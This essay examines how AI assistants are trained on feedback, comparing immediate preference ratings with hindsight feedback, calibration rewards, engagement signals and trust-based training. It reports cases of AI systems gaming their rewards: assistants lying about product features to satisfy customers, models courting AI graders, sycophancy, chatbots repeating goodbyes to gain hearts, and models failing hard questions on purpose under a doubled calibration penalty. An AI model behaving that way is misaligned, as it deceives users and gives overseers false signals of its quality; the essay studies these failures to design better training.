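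Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI's current model GPT-6.2 Astra behaves somewhat like this. In his review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he finds it able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, and "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". He reports that most people's reactions to it have been negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

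These are impressions rather than measurements, and they don't show how OpenAI trained the model. But the complaint is nearly the opposite of the one about GPT-4o in 2025. Early users liked GPT-4o, but it gave bad advice. A developer that relies less on users' approval may get a model that people find capable but don't enjoy using.

### How often models guess

An AI that doesn't know a fact can decline to answer or guess. Guessing may look more useful at first, and declining gives people better grounds for trust. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm calls its measure the hallucination rate, and Artificial Analysis (2025) defines it as follows:

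rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions the model declined)

The rate varies widely among the leading models. In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. In late October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11 percent and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

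The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first, with a rate of 59 percent, answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines to answer 16, so 28 percent of the answers it gives are wrong. The second, with a rate of 4 percent, gives fewer than 2 wrong answers, which is under 3 percent of its answers. A user could depend on the second model's answers far more, even though both models give the same number of correct ones.

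In this example, the second model is more dependable without being less informative. That is easier to suppose than to achieve, since a model that can't tell which of its answers are wrong has to withhold some correct ones too. But some improvement is possible without that cost. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. (The firm removed the easiest questions from the test in October, so the September figures are not directly comparable with the later ones.)

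These rates don't measure what RLHF does, because the companies' models differ in size, data and every stage of training, and Artificial Analysis did not test the effect of any of these. Preference labels could encourage guessing if labelers reward a confident answer without noticing that it is wrong. Training on checkable answers could encourage it too. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing raises a model's average score whenever it has any chance of being right.

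The scoring rule can change that. Artificial Analysis's overall score for the same test adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining to answer. A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right therefore loses 0.4 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance is above 50 percent. A developer who rewarded answers this way would discourage wild guesses without asking anyone which response they preferred.

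## Would other feedback give a better training signal?

Penalizing wrong answers works only where someone knows the right one. For other advice, developers could ask people to judge it later, ask them more specific questions, or record what they do. Each signal measures something different from people's first preference, and an AI could learn to exploit any of them.

### Asking people after they know the consequences

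People who rate advice as soon as they read it have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice influences their guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested what happens when people learn the outcome before they rate the advice.

In their main setting, a chatbot helped a customer choose among three versions of a product, such as a television. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the products' features, some of which the store left unspecified. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to two stores' chatbots, decided what to buy, and judged which store gave better service. For immediate feedback, it judged the stores before learning whether the purchase met the requirement; for hindsight feedback, it judged them afterward.

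Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these comparisons to train smaller models as shopping assistants with two methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the AI against a reward model, as in the last section, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The researchers scored buying an unsuitable product as −1 and buying nothing as 0. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

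Training on immediate feedback produced assistants that satisfied customers but led to poor outcomes. On a scale from −1 to 1, satisfaction with Llama-2-7B was 0.97 with PPO and 0.95 with DPO, but average outcomes were −0.71 and −0.51. One assistant claimed that a television had 8K resolution when the store had not specified the resolution. With hindsight feedback, the average outcome was 0.18 for both methods.

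The researchers then tested two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Participants chose what to ask, read pre-generated answers, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which determined the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
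|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are too close to tell apart even though the outcomes differed, so a developer who asked only at the end of the conversation would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. Participants did not rate trust, so the study can't show whether they also trusted the two assistants equally. The second rating still measures approval, but participants gave it knowing what had happened, as with the later ratings of forecasts in Teigen and colleagues' experiments.

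### When simulated consequences are good enough

During training, a model simulated the consequences, so nobody had to wait for a delivery. This can work even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, as long as the chatbot's claims can't influence the simulation.

Suppose no television in the store has 8K resolution. A customer who hears the truth leaves and rates the service 3. A customer who hears a lie buys a television and rates the service 5 at first, but 1 after learning the truth. If the simulator wrongly reports 8K resolution one time in five, the lie's average rating is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, which is less than 3. Lying gets a higher average rating than the truth only if the simulator is wrong more than half the time. But if the simulator took its facts from the conversation, it would treat the lie as true, and lying would again get the higher rating.

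Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator, replacing Llama-3.1-70B with the small assistant model itself. With PPO, the average outcome fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

Shopping is an easy case, though, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. A simulator predicting how someone would feel five years after leaving a job might err consistently in one direction. If a simulator predicted that a useless supplement would cure insomnia, an AI could earn high ratings by recommending the supplement, without having to deceive the simulator. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

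Hindsight feedback also reflects only what the customer finds out. In one example from the study, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it, learned that it met the requirement, and had no reason to complain. By the study's formula, this purchase still scores 0.81. Giving evaluators information about the products they did not buy would help, but real customers rarely have that information.

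Luck also affects hindsight ratings. Someone who follows sensible advice and has a bad result may blame the adviser, so training on these ratings could discourage advice that is usually right but occasionally goes badly wrong.

### Asking separate questions and choosing the weights

Developers could ask people separately about usefulness, correctness and trust, then decide how much each should count. Others could see and dispute these weights, unlike the ones hidden in a preference label.

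Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on all five of their labelers' separate ratings and another on helpfulness alone. The first scored 92.4 on a standard test and the second scored 93.0. The other ratings could still be useful, because the test only measures whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, not whether it can show that one is more helpful and the other more accurate.

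Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot with three reward models. One scored helpfulness as annotators judged it, one scored safety, and one predicted whether a user would react to a reply with a heart. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in every version, and varied the weight for hearts.

| Weight for hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
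|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reactions came from a live test with at least a million prompts for each version. Users put a heart on about one reply in a thousand, so the 28 percent increase means roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Training made the chatbot more cheerful. It also made the chatbot say goodbye more often, because people often leave a heart when a conversation ends. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

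The loss of helpfulness is hard to judge from the table because a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero. A 16 percent fall in its score doesn't mean the replies were 16 percent less helpful. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a warm goodbye can't make up for a useless reply.

Neither group collected ratings of trust. Even if they had, the halo effect would have limited what the weights could do. If each rating again combines a general impression with a specific judgment, and usefulness has a weight of w and trust has the rest, the reward is

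w × (general + usefulness) + (1 − w) × (general + trust) = general + w × usefulness + (1 − w) × trust

The general impression affects every rating, so averaging the ratings doesn't reduce it, whatever the weights. If the general impression and the part specific to each rating all vary equally and independently, the impression accounts for half the variation in a single rating, two-thirds in an average of two, and three-quarters in an average of three. Averaging the answers to more questions therefore strengthens the halo effect, and an AI could raise every rating at once just by being more pleasant.

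Subtracting one rating from the other removes the general impression, but it shows only whether a reply is more useful than trustworthy, not whether it is good. Having different people answer each question would remove the effect of one rater's mood, but not the effect of an assertive style, which Hosking and colleagues found can hide errors from raters in general. For correctness, at least, developers can avoid the problem by checking facts instead of asking for impressions.

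### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also train an AI to state how likely its answer is to be correct, and reward it for being right about that. This captures calibration, which is a property of the AI's answers and not anyone's opinion of them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this formula:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. It is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that someone gets the best average score by stating their true chance of being right. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60 percent chance of being correct.

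| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The AI gets the highest average reward by reporting its confidence honestly. That average is p², where p is its chance of being right, so it can also raise its reward by finding a better answer. If the reward were only a point for being correct, every row would average 0.60 and the reward would not encourage honest confidence.

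*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from the fact that users need different levels of confidence. One person might try a restaurant on a 50 percent chance that it is open, while another might want 99 percent certainty about a drug dose. Suppose someone acts on an answer only if the AI's confidence is above a threshold t, gains 1 − t if the answer is right, and loses t if it is wrong. Adding up the results over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives exactly half of Damani and colleagues' reward, so their formula gives equal weight to cautious and adventurous users.

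The balance between rewarding correctness and rewarding calibration matters, because an AI rewarded for calibration alone can get a perfect score by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Such an AI would be useless, even though it would never mislead anyone about its reliability. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model trained this way got almost every question wrong.

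If the AI still earns a point for correctness but the calibration penalty is doubled, an honest answer earns an average of p × (2p − 1), where p is the chance that the answer is correct. This is negative when p is below one half, so the AI does better by failing on purpose at hard questions. Tan and colleagues saw this on a set of questions with some of the source documents removed. Accuracy was 53 percent on easy questions and 10 percent on hard ones, compared with 63 and 21 percent after training on correctness alone. Some models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on one set of math problems but hardly changed on another. With the undoubled penalty, accuracy stayed close to that of training on correctness alone.

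Damani and colleagues' reward worked well on the kind of question they trained on. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0 percent accuracy and an average gap of 0.37 between stated confidence and accuracy. Their reward cut the gap to 0.03 and gave 62.1 percent accuracy. It worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of question, where the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 from training on correctness alone.

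In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) tried to reduce this remaining overconfidence by having the AI also rate its confidence in its reasoning. Their method adds a penalty when the answer is right but the two confidence ratings differ, and another when the answer is wrong but the AI was confident in its reasoning. They trained Qwen3-8B on math and tested it on math and other tasks.

| Reward | Accuracy, math | Confidence gap, math | Accuracy, other tasks | Confidence gap, other tasks |
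|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Damani and colleagues | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

Calibration barely reduced this model's accuracy. But a version of Llama-8B scored 59.5 percent in math with the correctness reward, 52.1 percent with Damani and colleagues' reward, and 56.7 percent with Lee and Lee's.

Part of Lee and Lee's improvement may come from teaching the AI to understate its confidence. Their extra penalties stop the reward from being a proper scoring rule. If both penalties had a weight of 1, an AI with a 60 percent chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by claiming about 48 percent. Understating confidence helps on unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to be overconfident, but it doesn't by itself distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On those tasks, Qwen3-8B got slightly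 better at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. The older Qwen2.5-7B did not, although its confidence gap shrank too.

These experiments used small models and questions with known answers. A stated percentage helps only if people understand it, and some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed did not.

### Using what people do

Behavior is harder to fake than a rating but often harder to interpret. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes daily, weekly or monthly return visits as a sign that the product is "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI says it pays attention to these visits, but does not present them as a reward in training.

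Other developers have come closer to training on return visits. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes reward models trained to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, accept a reply without asking for another, or both. In a 30-day test, users stopped returning more slowly when a reward model helped choose the replies.

People may return to an AI because its advice was useful, but also out of habit, loneliness, or the lack of a free alternative. Someone who gets half an answer to a tax question may return in five minutes, when a complete answer might have been all they needed for a year. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to an AI that took their side, so rewarding return visits could reward sycophancy.

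It is also hard to judge any particular reply from return visits. Han and colleagues found that when the share of replies a new user marked with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. If half of users would otherwise have stayed, about 52 percent would stay at those higher odds. The chatbot most strongly optimized for hearts raised the share of replies with hearts by less than 0.03 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02 percent.

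Training an AI on whether people follow its advice would measure how much people rely on the AI, and it could get more reward by becoming more persuasive. Training it on whether people later get good results is closer to what they want from advice, but the results are slow to arrive and noisy. If one version of an AI raised people's chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a developer would need results from about 1,600 people for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An AI could also improve its record by steering people toward modest goals they were likely to reach anyway.

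### Why trust should match reliability

Han and colleagues suggest that developers could also use trust as a signal in future. If this meant training an AI to be trusted as much as possible, it would be a mistake, because trusting an unreliable adviser does harm.

Suppose someone is right 75 percent of the time without help, and an AI is right 90 percent of the time on half of their questions and 50 percent of the time on the other half. Someone who always follows the AI will be right 70 percent of the time, which is worse than ignoring it. Someone who follows it only where it is reliable will be right 82.5 percent of the time. An AI trained to maximize trust would push people toward always following it, and it could do so just by sounding sure of everything.

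In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to be trusted only when their answers were right. One model answered trivia questions, and another acted as a listener who accepted or rejected each answer. The researchers hid the answer itself from the listener, so that it had to judge by the wording. They then trained the first model to prefer responses in which the listener accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one, and they treated acceptance of a wrong answer as the worst result.

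Five people judged about 80 answers from each model, leaving out questions whose answers they already knew. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, a fall of 47 percent, while accepting almost the same number of right answers, 31 and 30. Expressing more confidence in right answers let the trained model express less in wrong ones. The test measured reliance, not reported trust, and five people is a very small sample, but users should want this change.

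This kind of reward also has a loophole, because a model could do well by giving wrong answers that the listener rejects. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ranked those as highly as right answers that the listener accepts. In tests with the simulated listener, the trained model declined to answer about 25 percent of questions, up from 1 percent before training. Declining seems to have been mostly the right choice, because the original model did much worse on those questions. A developer would still need to reward correct answers separately.

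People may also approve less of an AI that earns trust this way, even if they get better at judging when to rely on it. Asked when the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, the trained model gave the right month with 100 percent confidence and added, "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find such answers annoying.

### The case for immediate preferences

All these alternatives require someone other than the user to decide what counts as good advice. Liang and colleagues scored the cheapest suitable television as the best purchase, but a real customer might pay more for one that looks nicer. Asking users which reply they prefer leaves that decision to them. They can also judge a wedding toast or a rewritten paragraph at once, so hindsight would add little.

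Preferences also cost less to collect than outcomes. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes human labels as expensive, especially in expert fields, but reduces the number needed by choosing pairs of replies that probably differ a lot in quality. With one comparison per prompt and as little as a sixth of the data, this method matched or beat earlier ones. An AI judge supplied the labels, so the experiment shows that fewer comparisons can be enough, but it didn't test whether human labelers would do equally well.

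First reactions often do track quality. Han and colleagues found that replies likely to get a heart generally scored higher on helpfulness as well, and that users gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. The trouble starts when developers train hard on those reactions. In Liang and colleagues' human study, immediate satisfaction correlated with how well people's purchases turned out when the assistant had learned from hindsight. When it had learned from immediate satisfaction, there was no significant correlation. (This doesn't prove that the correlations differ, but it is the pattern to expect if an AI learns to please people without helping them.)

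Developers could therefore use immediate ratings to monitor an AI that they train on something else. But if they keep releasing whichever version gets the best ratings, they will be selecting for first impressions again.
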